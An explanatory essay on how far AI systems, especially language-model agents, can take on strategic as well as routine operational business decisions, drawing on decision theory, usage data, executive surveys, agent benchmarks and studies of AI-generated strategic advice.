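# How Far AI Systems Can Move from Routine Operational Work to Strategic Decisions

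## What separates operational from strategic decisions

Operational decisions, such as how much milk a supermarket orders each night, are frequent and have clear goals and quick feedback. Strategic decisions, such as whether the supermarket should open shops abroad, are rare, commit large resources, are hard to reverse and take a long time to show results. Computers have made many operational decisions for more than half a century. It is less certain whether AI systems can also advise on strategic decisions, and then make them, and much of the difficulty comes from the nature of these decisions.

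Most of the AI systems discussed here contain a language model, a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next and can therefore answer questions, write, and work through problems in words. An agent is a language model that can use tools, such as a web browser or a company's ordering software, and take many actions in a row towards a goal. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) notes that researchers use the word both for systems that only call a tool and for systems that pursue an objective over many steps. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools and memory and controls what information it receives at each step. Any test of an agent therefore tests the model and the harness together.

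### Two classifications from the 1960s

In *The New Science of Management Decision* (1960), the economist Herbert Simon placed decisions on a continuum from programmed to nonprogrammed, according to how people deal with them. A decision is programmed to the extent that it is routine and the organisation has worked out a definite procedure for it. A nonprogrammed decision has no such procedure, because the problem is new, its structure is elusive, or it matters enough to deserve its own treatment. The decision-maker must then fall back on a "general capacity" for "intelligent, adaptive, problem-oriented action".

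Robert Anthony of Harvard Business School sorted decisions by purpose. In his 1965 book, strategic planning means deciding on an organisation's objectives, the resources for reaching them, and the policies that govern those resources. Management control means making sure that the organisation uses its resources effectively and efficiently to meet those objectives. Operational control means making sure that specific tasks, such as making a particular part, are done effectively and efficiently.

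A year earlier, Anthony (1964), in *Framework for Analysis*, had called the lowest level "technical control" and offered a sharper test for it. An activity belongs there if someone can work out, at least approximately, the best relation between its inputs and outputs. Stock control qualifies because a firm that knows the demand for an item, the cost of making and storing it, the production time and the loss from an unfilled order can calculate the best stock level, and reasonable people will accept the answer. A company's legal department falls outside technical control because no formula gives the right amount of legal work, and two managers who disagree about it have no objective way to settle the matter. Anthony thought that the rules of technical control could in principle be programmed into a computer, and that the choice between machine and clerk was mostly one of cost. He saw no comparable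 method for strategy, and warned that too systematic an approach there would probably stifle creativity.

A decision can be strategic without being nonprogrammed. Gorry and Morton (1971), in *A Framework for Management Information Systems*, separated the two properties by crossing Simon's distinction with Anthony's. They classed choosing a factory site and choosing an oil company's mix of large tankers, small tankers and pipelines as strategic decisions that models can largely settle. Deciding which job goes on which machine in a workshop is operational, but in 1971 nobody had a good automatic method for it. Mergers and new products are both strategic and unstructured. A computer that picks a good factory site has therefore made a strategic decision, but of the structured kind that most resembles stock control.

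The range of decisions a procedure can handle also changes over time. Gorry and Morton recall that reordering stock was once the job of a well-paid middle manager, whose skill noticeably affected profits. By the time they wrote, a formula for the economic order quantity did better on standard items than most people. They expected procedures to take over more decisions, but thought managers would still have plenty to do because ten more problems were waiting for every one solved. However, stock reordering was well suited to a formula because its costs were known and the same decision came up repeatedly. Its history doesn't show how far procedures can take over decisions that lack both features.

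### Five properties

The table compares operational and strategic decisions on five properties, drawn mostly from Simon's and Anthony's accounts. It describes the two extremes, and many real decisions combine properties from both columns.

| Property | Operational decision | Strategic decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frequency | Daily or weekly | Once in several years, on no fixed schedule |
| Clarity of goal | One agreed measure, such as cost | Several goals, whose weights are themselves in dispute |
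| Delay of feedback | Days or weeks | Years |
| Reversibility | The next decision corrects the last | Undoing it costs much of what the organisation put in |
| Comparable past cases | Thousands, many from the same organisation | A handful, mostly from other organisations |

Neither man's definition includes reversibility, though Simon's word "consequential" comes close. Reversibility belongs in the comparison because managers can experiment with decisions they can reverse. A shop chain can try a new ordering rule in ten shops for a month and drop it if it fails, but it can't test the purchase of a foreign competitor that way. Managers sometimes make a strategic decision more reversible by taking it in stages, such as by opening one shop abroad before opening sixty, but they learn little from one shop about how sixty would do or how local rivals would respond to them.

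A decision that one firm rarely makes may still have many past cases because it is common across the industry. Gorry and Morton observed that operational problems look much alike from one organisation to the next, so a general model needs only local adjustments, whereas managers tend to see unstructured problems as unique to their own organisation. Managers are sometimes right about this, but they may also not have looked hard enough for precedents.

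### What a chain of shops can learn from its own results

A hypothetical retail chain reorders 500 products every week and enters a new country once every five years. Each year it can learn from 500 × 52 = 26,000 reordering results, but from an average of only 0.2 market entries.

The chain might run its old ordering rule on half of the orders and a new one on the other half. Suppose the old rule gets the stock level right 80% of the time and the new one 82%. After a year, the two-point gap would be about four times its standard error (the typical size of a difference that chance alone produces in samples that large), so the chain could be confident that the new rule is better. Now suppose the chain compares two ways of choosing which countries to enter, one that succeeds 50% of the time and another that succeeds 70% of the time. Although this gap is ten times as wide, the chain would need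 about 46 entries of each kind before the gap reached two standard errors. At one entry every five years, those 92 entries would take 460 years.

The figure of 26,000 is somewhat high because the results are not independent: a heatwave or a public holiday shifts the sales of many products at once. Even if only one result in a hundred added new information, the chain would still have 260 useful results a year from its reordering. The figure of 0.2 is also too high. It may take several years to find out whether a foreign venture is profitable, and by then the managers who chose it may have left and the market may have changed. The chain also never finds out what would have happened if it had not expanded abroad, whereas it can test two reordering rules side by side.

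This applies to any system that improves by comparing its choices with their results, including a neural network, a formula that someone retunes each quarter, and a board of directors. Few directors see more than a handful of market entries in a career, so neither people nor machines can become good at such decisions through repetition in the job. Both must bring knowledge from elsewhere, such as other firms' histories, economics, simulations, and general reasoning. Earlier business software needed a procedure that someone had already worked out, but a language model comes with broad knowledge and some ability to apply it to new cases, which is why it is worth asking again whether software can make strategic decisions. How well language models can apply their knowledge to these decisions is an empirical question, and scarce feedback makes it hard to answer. Anthony, comparing strategic planning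 with management control, rated the soundness of a strategic plan "extremely difficult" to appraise.

Many decisions fall between the two ends, and much of this middle ground belongs to Anthony's category of management control, where he put most pricing. When the chain changes the price of one jam, sales respond within days, and software can learn from thousands of such changes. A policy of matching every rival's price is harder to learn from, because its effects depend on how rivals and customers adapt over a year or more. A chain that hires 400 shop assistants a year has enough cases to compare, though it waits months to see how each one performs and never learns how the people it turned down would have done. When it hires a finance director, it has almost as few comparable cases as when it enters a new country. For decisions in this middle ground, Gorry and Morton proposed that the computer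 handle the steps that follow rules and the manager handle the rest.

### The parts of a strategic decision

Dividing the work of a decision requires a list of its steps. Simon named three phases. In "intelligence", a term he used in its military sense, people search for conditions that call for a decision; in "design" they invent and analyse courses of action; in "choice" they select one. He added that the phases nest, so work on the options may send people back to look for new facts. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) asked which functions of a system engineers should automate and to what extent. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, lists their four stages as acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and executing it. Execution matters a great deal for strategy because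 most of the work comes after the choice. It helps to divide a strategic decision into five parts.

A shop chain considering expansion abroad illustrates the parts of a strategic decision. Its sales at home have gone flat, and somebody has to frame the problem. The home market may be full, or the shops may have grown shabby, and going abroad makes sense only if the market is full. Somebody then has to propose options, such as opening new shops, buying a local chain, selling through a website, or staying put. Each option needs a forecast of costs, sales and the chance of failure. The chain then commits to a plan by signing leases and hiring a country manager, and has to adjust it as results come in. After eighteen months of losses, it has to judge whether to persist, change the format or leave. Finally, somebody has to be responsible for the decision, which means having the recognised right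 to make it and answering to owners, staff and courts for the outcome.

In the advisory role, a person or system supplies some or all of the framing, options and forecast, and a person makes the decision. In the executive role, a person or system also makes the decision, commits the resources and adjusts course afterwards, and someone must carry the responsibility. Anthony described the same division among people. Staff collect information and make calculations, while line managers, who run the business, make the significant decisions. An adviser can do well by answering one question at a time, but an executive has to notice without being asked when a forecast no longer holds. A good record as an adviser is therefore weak evidence of fitness for the executive role. Advisers do have power, however, because they can limit the options a board considers.

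### Four degrees of handover

People can give a system more or less of any decision. Four degrees of handover cover most cases:

- The system informs. It reports that a rival has closed a third of its shops in Portugal, and leaves the chain's managers to make of that what they will.
- The system recommends. It compares four countries and advises the board to enter Portugal.
- The system decides subject to approval. It picks a site for the first shop and prepares the lease, which goes out once a director agrees.
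- The system decides alone. It reorders the milk each night, and a manager may look at the log in the morning.

Engineers have drawn finer scales, beginning with the ten levels that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published in 1978. A version for air traffic control on the aviation-safety site SKYbrary distinguishes a computer that suggests many alternatives from one that ranks them and one that recommends a single course. The difference matters for strategy because a single recommendation leaves the board much less to think about than a list does.

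Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An approver steps in only when the agent gets stuck or proposes a consequential action, and an observer can intervene only by switching the agent off. They treat autonomy as a design choice, separate from capability. A developer can require a highly capable agent to consult its user before every action, or let a weak one run unattended on a simple task. An agent's level of autonomy therefore does not prove how capable it is, and caution, law or habit may keep that level low.

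Feng and colleagues also worry that disengaged users will approve whatever an agent proposes. They argue that when approval takes one click and no thought, an agent that needs it may be about as risky as one that doesn't. The risk is probably greater with a strategic decision than with an order for milk, because the director who approves the lease may have no independent way to check the forecast behind it.

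Shneiderman rejects ladders of this kind because they imply that more automation always means less human control. He argues that good design can provide a high level of both, as when a surgical robot lets a surgeon make a more precise cut. His objection has merit for strategy too, since a board could let software do nearly all of the analysis and still keep firm control of the choice. But a board may wait years to see the results of its decision, while a surgeon sees each cut immediately. Stating how much of each part of a decision is handed over is therefore more informative than giving one figure for the whole. The chain's software might propose the options without supervision, make forecasts that an analyst must approve, and play no part in deciding when to close the foreign shops.

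## Which operational work AI systems now carry out

AI systems now do a great deal of operational work, but estimates of how much they do without a person checking vary widely. The most detailed public record is the Economic Index, a series of reports that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude language models, has published since February 2025. The reports draw on large samples of real use, and Claude itself reads and labels the transcripts. The index covers only Anthropic's customers. It also counts an email and an investment memo as one conversation each, so it shows how often people hand over work but gives little information about the stakes.

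### Delegation in Claude's usage records

Anthropic (2026) sorts conversations into five types, grouped as automation or augmentation. Automation covers directive conversations, in which the user hands over a whole task, such as translating a document, and feedback loops, in which the user asks for an edited email and then a more casual version. Augmentation covers task iteration (the user and model develop a piece of work together), validation (the user asks the model to check existing work) and learning (the user wants something explained).

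The first edition of Anthropic's Economic Index, *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025), classed 57% of chat conversations as augmentation and 43% as automation. By September 2025 automation had become more common than augmentation. Briefly's *Anthropic Economic Index*, a summary of that month's edition, reports that directive conversations alone rose from 27% to 39% in eight months. In November 2025 augmentation was again more common, at 52% to 45%, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Says Most Gen AI Use Still Involves Human Oversight*, and Anthropic recorded a further slight rise in augmentation in February 2026. Chat users have therefore not moved steadily towards delegation.

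Companies can also connect Claude to their own software through an application programming interface (API), so that a program sends the requests and nobody needs to be present. Delegation is much more common in this kind of use. In the September 2025 edition, about 77% of API traffic handed over full tasks, according to Particle.news' *Anthropic Index Finds Enterprise AI Skewing Toward Automation, Intensifying Jobs Policy Debate*. By February 2026 the automated share had fallen sharply, though Anthropic still described API work as far more likely to be directive. Part of the fall may be because Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programming, has come to supply a large share of the API sample, and it splits each job into many small calls that are labelled separately.

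The newest edition, from June 2026, gives no overall split. Anthropic instead rated each conversation from 1 to 5 on how much it left for Claude to decide. Calculations and translations scored lowest, while apps, websites and presentations scored high because they involve many choices. Claude Code sessions averaged 0.37 points more than conversations in chat and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. About two thirds of that gap arose because people left more to Claude on the same kind of task. To produce a blog post, for example, the median chat or Cowork conversation took 13 rounds, while the median Claude Code session took a single human prompt. A gap of 0.26 points remained when Anthropic compared only sessions that used its mid-range Sonnet models. People therefore delegated more in one product than in another even with the same class of model, which supports the view of Feng and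 colleagues that autonomy is partly a design choice.

### Management tasks

Anthropic matches conversations with Claude to the tasks in O*NET, a US government catalogue of what people in each occupation do. Tasks from management occupations rose from 3% of chat traffic in November 2025 to 5% in February 2026. Anthropic attributes the rise to both analytical work, such as preparing an investment memo, and replies to customers' questions. The share of management tasks is a poor measure of how much strategic work Claude does, because it counts customer replies, which almost never inform a strategic decision, along with investment memos, which may.

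In the June edition, management tasks made up 4% of sessions, although managers made up 23% of the roughly 9,700 Claude users whose survey answers Anthropic linked to their usage. The respondents are not a representative sample of workers, but the gap suggests that managers mostly use Claude for things other than managing. Many may see little point in using it to manage, since respondents often named judgment and management as abilities that AI lacks. A simpler explanation is that much of a manager's work is talking to people, which doesn't produce text to give Claude.

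Of the conversations in which Claude produced a plan or strategy, 49% were personal, and the most common personal plans included travel itineraries and workout schedules. Another 44% were for work, mostly strategies for new businesses or for publishing content. Two kinds of API workflow at least doubled their share between November 2025 and February 2026. One finds sales leads and drafts emails to them. The other monitors markets, proposes specific investments and keeps traders informed, so it is at the second degree of handover, where the system makes recommendations.

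### What companies report

Chief executives describe much more independent decision-making by AI than these records suggest. *Rewiring the C-suite* (IBM Institute for Business Value, 2026) reports a survey of 2,000 chief executives and equivalent leaders in 33 geographies and 21 industries, which IBM's research arm and Oxford Economics conducted between February and April 2026. Half of the organisations had annual revenue or budgets of at least $5.8 billion. The executives said that AI makes 25% of operational decisions "without human intervention", and they expected 48% by 2030. IBM's examples are updating prices, allocating inventory, rerouting shipments and automatically repairing faults in computer systems.

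These are executives' estimates, and no one checked them against company logs. What counts as one decision is also unclear. The retail chain from the previous section makes 26,000 reordering decisions a year. If software makes all of them and people make another 1,000 operational decisions, such as which supplier to drop, software makes 96% of the total. Its share could be far lower if decisions were weighted by the money at stake. An executive who answers "25%" might have counted decisions, weighted them by money, or done neither.

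Executives have also been too optimistic before. In 2024, nearly half expected AI to serve mainly to drive growth by 2026, but only 10% reported this in 2026. The comparison is imperfect because IBM changed its definition of advanced AI in between, from generative AI to agents. IBM also has a commercial interest in a high forecast, since it sells AI systems and advice on using them. One of its own case studies is more modest than the headline figure. In two months, a platform at the Italian insurer Unipol analysed more than 800 events in the company's computer systems and escalated 538 of them, or up to two thirds, rather than resolving them itself. It did cut response times from 20 minutes to 90 seconds.

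In the survey's only figure on strategy, 64% of the executives said they were comfortable "making major strategic decisions based on AI-generated input". This gives AI an advisory role, since the executive still makes the decision, and the input could be anything from a market summary to a full recommendation. The IBM Institute for Business Value presents the figure as a shift in mindset from 2025, when 62% said generative AI was too risky for their core business functions. The questions differ, so comparing the answers can't show how far opinion has moved.

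*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), published by McKinsey, a consultancy that also advises companies on AI, reports that 40% of respondents from organisations with revenue above $1 billion were scaling AI agents, meaning that they had taken them beyond trials. That share was 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations it stayed at 22%. The share of respondents who reported any effect on earnings before interest and taxes also stayed flat, at 37%. Firms that are scaling agents may still make most of their decisions without them.

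Interviews help explain why companies can use AI more without making more profit. For Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), economists interviewed people at 58 companies that use Claude and scored close to 300 uses. Inc. Russia reports that 55% of these uses increased the amount or quality of work, while 19% had no tangible effect. In 5% of cases, checking the output took up the time saved, and in 6% another stage of the work held back the result. The most common complaint was the volume of output that people had to check, with 49 mentions, compared with four for regulation. Under30CEO's *AI Adoption Is Driving Output, Not Layoffs, Anthropic Study Finds* adds that when engineers write code faster, reviews, sales and strategy calls have to keep pace or the gains stall. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) also identifies human attention as the bottleneck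 for the output of Anthropic's own agents.

### Older software and language-model agents

Much of the work behind IBM's 25% probably involves no language model. Airlines have used software to adjust fares since the 1980s, and retailers have long used it to reorder stock. This software takes a demand forecast, costs and limits as numbers, then searches for the choice with the lowest cost or highest profit. It is fast and consistent, but if a supplier emails that its factory has flooded, somebody has to turn the news into numbers before the software can use it.

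An agent can read a supplier's email, find the affected orders and write to another supplier. It can therefore handle cases that nobody anticipated, but it is harder to show that its choice was the best available or that it would make the same choice again. A firm can combine an agent with an optimiser by letting the agent update the supply figures and the optimiser recalculate the orders.

IBM does not say how much of the 25% comes from each kind of software. In McKinsey's survey of 1,719 respondents, 12% were scaling agents in IT, 11% in knowledge management, 10% in software engineering and only 3% in manufacturing, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*. The two surveys have different samples, so the comparison is not conclusive, but agents are unlikely to make a quarter of the decisions about stock and shipments if so few firms have scaled them in physical operations.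 Most of the 25% more likely comes from software that follows fixed procedures, continuing the spread that Gorry and Morton described, so it is weak evidence about how well language models would handle strategic decisions.

### How long a task an agent can finish

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures agents by the length of the tasks they can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, has the agent attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve relating the agent's success rate to the time people needed. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate. A horizon of two hours means the agent completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, however long the agent itself takes.

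METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 214 minutes, though a correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reached about 12 hours. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks, so it gave only a lower bound of 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

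A company that wants to leave an agent unsupervised needs a success rate well above 50%. METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, published in December 2025 and based on an earlier version of the suite, put the 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes but the 80% horizon at only 27 minutes. If an agent had a constant chance of failing in each minute that a task would take a human, as the philosopher Toby Ord suggested in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), the 80% horizon would be ln 0.8 ÷ ln 0.5, or about 32%, of the 50% horizon. That would be 93 minutes for Opus 4.5. The measured figure is much lower, which suggests that the model failed some short tasks while completing some long ones, so a manager can't judge from a task's length alone whether it is safe to delegate.

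METR's tasks also differ from most office work. They come mainly from software, have clear instructions, can be scored automatically and seldom require the agent to deal with other people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the measure, found that models did worse on "messier" tasks, such as those with unclear goals or a changing environment. A 12-hour horizon in software therefore doesn't mean that the same model can do 12 hours of a buyer's or a branch manager's work.

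Two benchmarks of paid work cover a wider range of jobs, and their first results differed widely. *GDPval* (Patwardhan et al., 2025), from OpenAI, uses tasks that experienced professionals in 44 occupations wrote based on their own work. Other professionals compared the model's output with a human expert's without knowing which was which. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the expert in 47.6% of cases, and in December 2025 OpenAI reported 70.9% for its own GPT-5.2. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) uses 240 complete freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and game design, and tests whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work. The best agent, Manus, met that standard on 2.5% of the projects.

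The gap has several likely causes. A *GDPval* task comes with instructions and reference files and usually ends in a document or spreadsheet. A freelance project may need many files in several media that work together, and one broken file can make the whole delivery useless. These results all date from 2025, and newer models very probably do better. The difference in difficulty still matters, because a firm that delegates a project needs all of it to work.

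### Twenty steps in a row

The retail chain might ask an agent to replace a failed supplier, a job with 20 steps that include finding the affected orders, comparing prices and checking contracts. If every step must succeed and failures are independent, an agent that succeeds at each step 99% of the time will complete the whole job 82% of the time (0.99²⁰). At 95% per step, this falls to 36%.

Real agents often notice a mistake and try again, which changes the result a great deal. Let *p* be the chance that an attempt succeeds and *c* the chance that the agent notices a failure. If the agent retries once when it notices a failure, a step succeeds with probability *p* + (1 − *p*) × *c* × *p*. The table applies this formula to the 20-step job with *p* at 95%.

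| Share of failures the agent notices | Success per step | Success over 20 steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 95% | 36% |
| Half | 97.4% | 59% |
| All | 99.75% | 95% |

An agent that gets 95% of steps right and notices every failure therefore does better than one that gets 99% right and notices none. Failures are easiest to notice where feedback is quick, as when a program crashes or a supplier rejects an order. Some steps, such as a payment sent to the wrong account, can't be retried. Failures also aren't independent. An agent that misreads the contract at step three may carry out the remaining 17 steps perfectly and still order the wrong goods. But if failures cluster in a few difficult jobs, more of the other jobs finish without error than the simple calculation predicts.

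Claude Code sessions that run into trouble often recover, but recovery often depends on the user. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. Among sessions that ran into trouble, such as an error or a failed test, 60% of those with novice users still ended in at least partial success, against about 80% of those with users rated intermediate or better. When success required hard evidence such as passing tests, the rates were 4% for novices and 15% for experts. Anthropic compared similar kinds of work, but experts may still have differed from novices in other ways. The results suggest that some sessions recovered because the user could see what had gone wrong and redirect the agent. A firm would lose that help if it left the agent alone.

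### Who chose the task

In nearly all of this evidence, a person had already chosen the task. METR wrote the tasks for its tests, professionals wrote those for *GDPval*, clients commissioned the freelance projects, and someone at the organizations IBM surveyed decided that software should set prices.

The Claude Code records come closest to showing who decides what. Anthropic separated planning decisions, such as what to do and what counts as done, from execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, and Claude made about 80% of the execution decisions. When Claude made more than 80% of the planning decisions, it took about 16 actions per prompt, compared with eight when users kept control of execution. But these planning decisions were made within a session that a person had started for a purpose. A transcript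 seldom shows why a company wanted the program or which other projects it turned down.

The Economic Index also doesn't measure how much control over strategy a company has given to AI. If the retail chain's managers told Claude to pick a country to enter and then followed its answer, the index would record one directive conversation, just as it would for the translation of a label. If the chain instead automated all of its orders while the board chose every new country itself, the automated share of its use would rise steeply, although the board would have kept all of its control over strategy.

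## Framing a problem and proposing strategic options

A company can carry out a plan well and still do badly if the plan addresses the wrong problem. If shabby shops are causing the retail chain's flat sales, even a careful comparison of foreign markets won't help. To frame the problem well, an adviser has to ask whether the question is the right one and look for facts missing from the request.

The options should also include some that rivals haven't thought of. If every grocery chain asks similar software for ideas and gets the same list, the best idea will soon earn little because everyone will pursue it. Many options exclude each other. The chain can be the cheapest grocer in town or charge more for better food and service, but the savings that allow low prices would worsen the service. If an adviser recommends both, someone else still has to choose between them.

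### Business plans from entrepreneurs and a model

*Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making* (Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim, 2024) compared entrepreneurs' business plans with plans by GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model behind the original ChatGPT. A European accelerator, which gives start-ups money, office space and advice, supplied 309 applications. The researchers excluded incomplete applications and those in the local language, then randomly selected five that the accelerator had accepted and five it had rejected. Each application described a problem, a solution, a market and a way of reaching customers. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 the entrepreneur's description of each problem, and it wrote the other three parts.

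The researchers recruited 250 judges online, all with experience of investing in start-ups. Each judge rated ten plans and saw either the entrepreneur's version or the model's version of each, without a label. The researchers had a model correct the language of the entrepreneurs' plans so that bad spelling would not affect the ratings. GPT-3.5's versions scored 0.14 standard deviations higher on average, a small difference. Judges recommended 57% of the entrepreneurs' versions for acceptance, and the model's versions about five percentage points more often. The advantage came from the rejected applications, where the model's versions scored 0.29 standard deviations higher. There was no difference in overall score for the five accepted applications.

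A model that is weak by present standards could therefore match good entrepreneurs on paper in three of the four parts. But the model was given a problem that an entrepreneur had already found and judged worth starting a company to solve.

In a second study, a language model scored 138 plans from a business-school competition on the same criteria as the 137 investors who had judged them. Its scores had a correlation of 0.52 with the investors' scores and explained about a quarter of their variation. The correlation was 0.57 for the financial part of the plans. It was lowest, at 0.21, for innovativeness, which matters most when a company wants an option its rivals have missed.

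The model and the investors may give similar scores because both identify good businesses, or because both rate the same kind of pitch highly. If the investors' scores have a correlation of 0.2 with the start-ups' later success, the model's correlation of 0.52 with the investors means that its own correlation with success could be anywhere within 0.52 × 0.2 ± √((1 − 0.52²)(1 − 0.2²)), or from −0.73 to 0.94. Agreement with the investors therefore doesn't show whether the model predicts success well or badly. Disagreement wouldn't show this either, since the investors might be wrong. Only a comparison with later results can, as in the venture tournament of *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026).

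Csaszar and colleagues also tried GPT-4 as a critic. They told it about a business school that planned to use a $1 billion gift to rebuild itself around technology and entrepreneurship, and the model produced 15 objections, including that the courses would quickly become outdated and that accreditation might be difficult. The researchers found all of them reasonable. They add that assigning staff to argue against a plan takes days of skilled work, and that a model does not risk angering a boss. A board can benefit from such a list even if the model has poor judgment, because one good objection among 15 may be enough to change a plan.

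### The same advice for different companies

Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026), in *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return*, a *Harvard Business Review* article, tested whether models fit their advice to the company that asks. They posed seven business tensions as choices between two options:

- explore new opportunities or exploit existing strengths
- centralise or decentralise
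- favour the short term or the long term
- compete or collaborate
- change radically or incrementally
- stand out from rivals (differentiation) or sell a standard product at low cost (commoditisation)
- use technology to replace workers (automation) or to assist them (augmentation)

The researchers varied the type of company, from a start-up to a conglomerate, and the wording of their prompts, sometimes asking for arguments on both sides. They ran 15,000 simulations and scenarios across seven models, including GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Grok, according to Rogelberg (2026) in *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere*.

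On most of the tensions, the models chose the same side whatever the company, favouring differentiation, augmentation and the long term. According to the University of Duisburg-Essen's *AI Strategy Consulting*, a summary of the study, the models differed notably only on the first tension, where ChatGPT leaned towards exploring and others towards exploiting. Romasanta and colleagues found that better prompts and richer descriptions of the company had limited effect. When the models didn't have to choose, they often recommended both options.

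Romasanta and colleagues call this "trendslop" and attribute it to training data in which "augmentation" sounds progressive and "commoditisation" sounds dated. That is plausible, but the answers alone can't prove it, since a model might also recommend differentiation because it suits most firms. Even then, the advice would be of little use. If differentiation is right for 70% of firms, an adviser who always recommends it will be right 70% of the time, but a board can't learn from the advice whether its firm is among the other 30%.

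A forced choice based on a short description is also a harsher test than a real consultation, in which a board could supply years of accounts and challenge the answer. But added detail had only a modest effect, which suggests that this would help less than one might hope. The bias does less harm if the board asks for options instead of a verdict. For example, the board can tell the model to make the best possible case for low prices. Romasanta and colleagues recommend using models to widen the range of options.

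### Dividing money between business units

In two benchmarks from 2026, a model acts as chief executive and must commit to a figure. *Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (Dai, Peng and colleagues, 2026) presents 13 scenarios about seven invented companies. The model must move capital between business units after considering conflicting advice from the heads of finance, technology, operations and marketing, who each have private information. The benchmark, CEO-Bench, shares its name with an unrelated test from a Princeton team in which agents run a simulated company.

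Fixed rules score each plan on how well it balances the advisers' concerns, whether the amount moved suits the company's condition, whether it accounts for earlier decisions, and whether it stays within the limits. Most scenarios have several acceptable answers. The table gives average scores out of 100.

| Model | Balancing advisers | Suitable boldness | Use of history | Respecting limits | Overall |
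| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-4-27B | 78 | 70 | 72 | 93 | 73.86 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 81 | 68 | 74 | 91 | 71.90 |
| Qwen-Plus | 74 | 61 | 67 | 86 | 67.17 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 69 | 63 | 65 | 82 | 65.82 |
| Nemotron-9B | 66 | 58 | 62 | 79 | 63.87 |

The models produced valid plans in 60 of 65 runs. Their most common failure, in 21 runs, was moving too little money for the company's situation. One company had 8.2 months of cash left and a fast-growing unit that needed investment. The marketing chief wanted to move 20–25% of the capital, while the finance chief warned that a large shift could alarm lenders. GPT-OSS-20B moved 12% and scored 85, while Claude 3.5 Haiku followed the marketing chief, moved 21% and scored 54.

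In another scenario, a unit that had received extra money for several rounds lost 35% of its market. Qwen-Plus moved 22% of the capital and scored 88, while Claude 3.5 Haiku moved only 3%, citing the unit's long-term potential, and scored 35. Claude 3.5 Haiku backed the growth unit in both scenarios, moving too much capital in the earlier one and too little in this one. This resembles the preference for the long term in the trendslop study, though two cases are too few to show that the cause is the same.

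Dai and colleagues conclude that models which engage more with conflicting advice act less decisively. The average scores offer little support for this, since the two models that balanced the advisers best also scored highest for boldness. The models are small or old, each faced each scenario once, and no human executives took the test, so the scores can't show how far the strongest current models fall short of a competent manager. In this version, a single model plays the advisers and the chief executive in one pass, so it never has to deal with an adviser who argues back.

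*Seeing Is Not Deciding* (Dai, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes C-SuiteBench, a benchmark built by an overlapping team. It has 50 scenarios and five tasks, and tests nine models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model does every task twice, once with a written report and once with the same report plus charts of finances, growth and operations. Answers are scored automatically from 0 to 1.

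| Task | Report only | Report and charts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Diagnose the company's main problem | 0.664 | 0.733 |
| Rank the evidence | 0.703 | 0.801 |
| Reallocate the budget | 0.661 | 0.585 |
| Forecast risks | 0.457 | 0.695 |
| Justify the decision to the board | 0.562 | 0.732 |

The charts raised the average score on four tasks but lowered all nine models' budget scores. Models with charts more often broke the numerical limits or favoured the wrong units. Any one kind of chart could help, but all three together lowered the budget score. The best single kind raised it by 0.052 over the report alone, though choosing the best of the three after seeing the results exaggerates the gain. When the researchers gave the models the same numbers as text, without charts, about 60% of the loss remained. The models therefore seem to have had more trouble with the quantity of numbers than with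 the pictures.

A chief executive who attaches every dashboard to a request may therefore get a better account of the risks but a worse budget. Ordinary software can check whether a budget adds up and send it back if it doesn't, but it can't check whether the money is going to the right unit.

These results should be treated with caution. Diagnosis and ranking answers earn credit for citing evidence in the charts, which a model without the charts can hardly do, so part of the gains on those tasks may come from the scoring. Two of the researchers checked 15 of the budget scenarios and agreed on which units should grow in 13. The paper also contains passages from an unrelated study of odours, and some averages in its text differ from those in its table. The averages given here are from the table.

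Of the tasks in either benchmark, diagnosis is the closest to framing a problem. But the researchers had already decided what the company's main problem was and listed the correct answers, so a model that found a better explanation would lose marks.

### Whether strategy needs a causal theory

Felin and Holweg (2024), in *Theory Is All You Need*, argue that AI will not replace people in decisions under uncertainty, because people reason from causal theories while AI predicts from data. They first compare how each learns language. They estimate that a model from early 2024 learned from about 13 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), roughly 356,000 times the 36.5 million words a child hears in five years at 20,000 words a day. They take such differences as evidence that the mind does more than find statistical patterns.

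Felin and Holweg argue that a language model learns which words tend to occur together, so its output reflects what people have already written. A person, they say, can believe something that the available data don't support, and can use a theory of cause and effect to decide what to try next. They call this mismatch between evidence and belief "data-belief asymmetry", and their main example is heavier-than-air flight. Before anyone had flown a powered aircraft, past results gave little reason to expect success, but someone with a theory of lift could build a wing, measure what it did and so create the missing data.

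The retail chain may face a small version of this. If it has never had a shop without tills, its sales records can't show how customers would respond to one. A manager who believes queues drive customers away has a reason to open such a shop and find out.

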